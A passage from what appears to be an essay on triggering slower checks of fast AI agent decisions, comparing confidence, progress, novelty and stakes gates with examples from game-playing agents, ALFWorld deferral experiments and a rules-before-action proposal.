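No version reached the exit in any of Bailo's 33 games. The fixed order to explore covered as much ground as reasoning, so much of the benefit seems to have come from sticking to a plan. Base Laya, the most sensitive model in the first part of the study, stood still for entire games when it played alone. It visited 81 squares with the fixed order and 66 with reasoning. The player died less often with reasoning than with the fixed order, but three games per version are too few to establish a difference.

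All 25 failed plans in the three versions that differed only in their gates ended at a closed door. The game software suggested opening the door, but Qwen did so only once. Bailo had told Qwen that some doors need keys, but the description it received didn't indicate whether a door was locked. In 17 cases, Qwen concluded that the door was locked and went to look for a key. A better gate wouldn't have helped in these cases, because Qwen had already been called at a suitable moment but lacked the information to correct the mistake.

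By the time one of these plans took effect, it was typically based on a picture between 9 and 29 seconds old. In the checking rule, k covers the time lost, but delay can also reduce c and increase d. A plan to open a door may be right when Qwen starts generating it but dangerous once an enemy has arrived. The fast model kept acting while Qwen planned, so Qwen could redirect the player but couldn't stop a bad action before it happened.

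Gates do better in tasks where nothing changes until the agent acts. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) used a smaller language model for the household tasks in ALFWorld and let a larger one take over a step when the smaller one was uncertain. The smaller model wrote some reasoning before each action, so its proposals weren't fast responses in the strict sense. Alone, it completed 68.3% of the tasks. When it deferred about 15% of its steps to GPT-5.2, the two models together completed 80.8%, about as many as GPT-5.2 did alone (78.3%).

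But deferring random steps to the stronger model gave 77.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the stronger model now and then, which may have gotten the smaller one out of a loop. The smaller model's uncertainty identified bad steps with an AUROC of about 0.7, so the gate still missed many of them. In these tasks, one bad step, such as walking into lava, can end the attempt.

### Progress, novelty and stakes

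Lack of progress can reveal a mistake even when the system is confident. When Jev kept repeating useless actions in text-based games, a program could have detected the repetition from the record of recent moves. But a check triggered by lack of progress comes only after something has gone wrong. It also misses mistakes that look like progress. An agent that keeps every preselected product in the grocery shop still moves through all six categories to the checkout. A robot that is rightly waiting for a kettle to boil, however, may appear to be stuck.

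A novelty gate opens when a situation is unlike those in the system's training. This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition for trusting intuition, that a person must have had a chance to learn the relevant cues. Such a gate might have opened when researchers took a beauty formula they had fitted to faces and applied it to other pictures. The novelty trigger in Doom worked differently, opening when the player had seen nothing new for a while.

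It is hard to decide which differences from earlier cases matter. A system that checked its response to every new chess position would run checks in almost every game. But if it relied on overall similarity to decide when to check, it could miss a small but decisive change. The video game levels with the moved coin looked much like the training levels, and an unwashed knife is a common sight in a kitchen.

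A system can also check its response, however confident it is, when a mistake would be serious. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent consult a set of rules before every consequential action, then go ahead, change its plan or ask a person. In the grocery shop, the agent could check the whole basket once before pressing "confirm", instead of checking each of its six choices separately. It could still change any product at that point.

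This kind of gate depends on recognising which actions are consequential. In ALFWorld, a seemingly trivial action, such as putting a knife in a drawer, can make the agent fail the task. If a language model judges in one pass whether an action is consequential, the gate relies on another fast response. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a model may judge the same action differently from one run to the next.

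Using several gates together catches more errors, but it also sends more right responses to be checked. Suppose confidence, progress, novelty and stakes gates each send 5% of right responses to be checked, independently. Together they would send about 19%. If the checks spoiled 1% of the right responses they received, they would spoil about 2 of every 1,000 right responses overall. At 27%, the rate at which GPT-6 spoiled Jev's right answers when Jev was least confident, they would spoil about 50.
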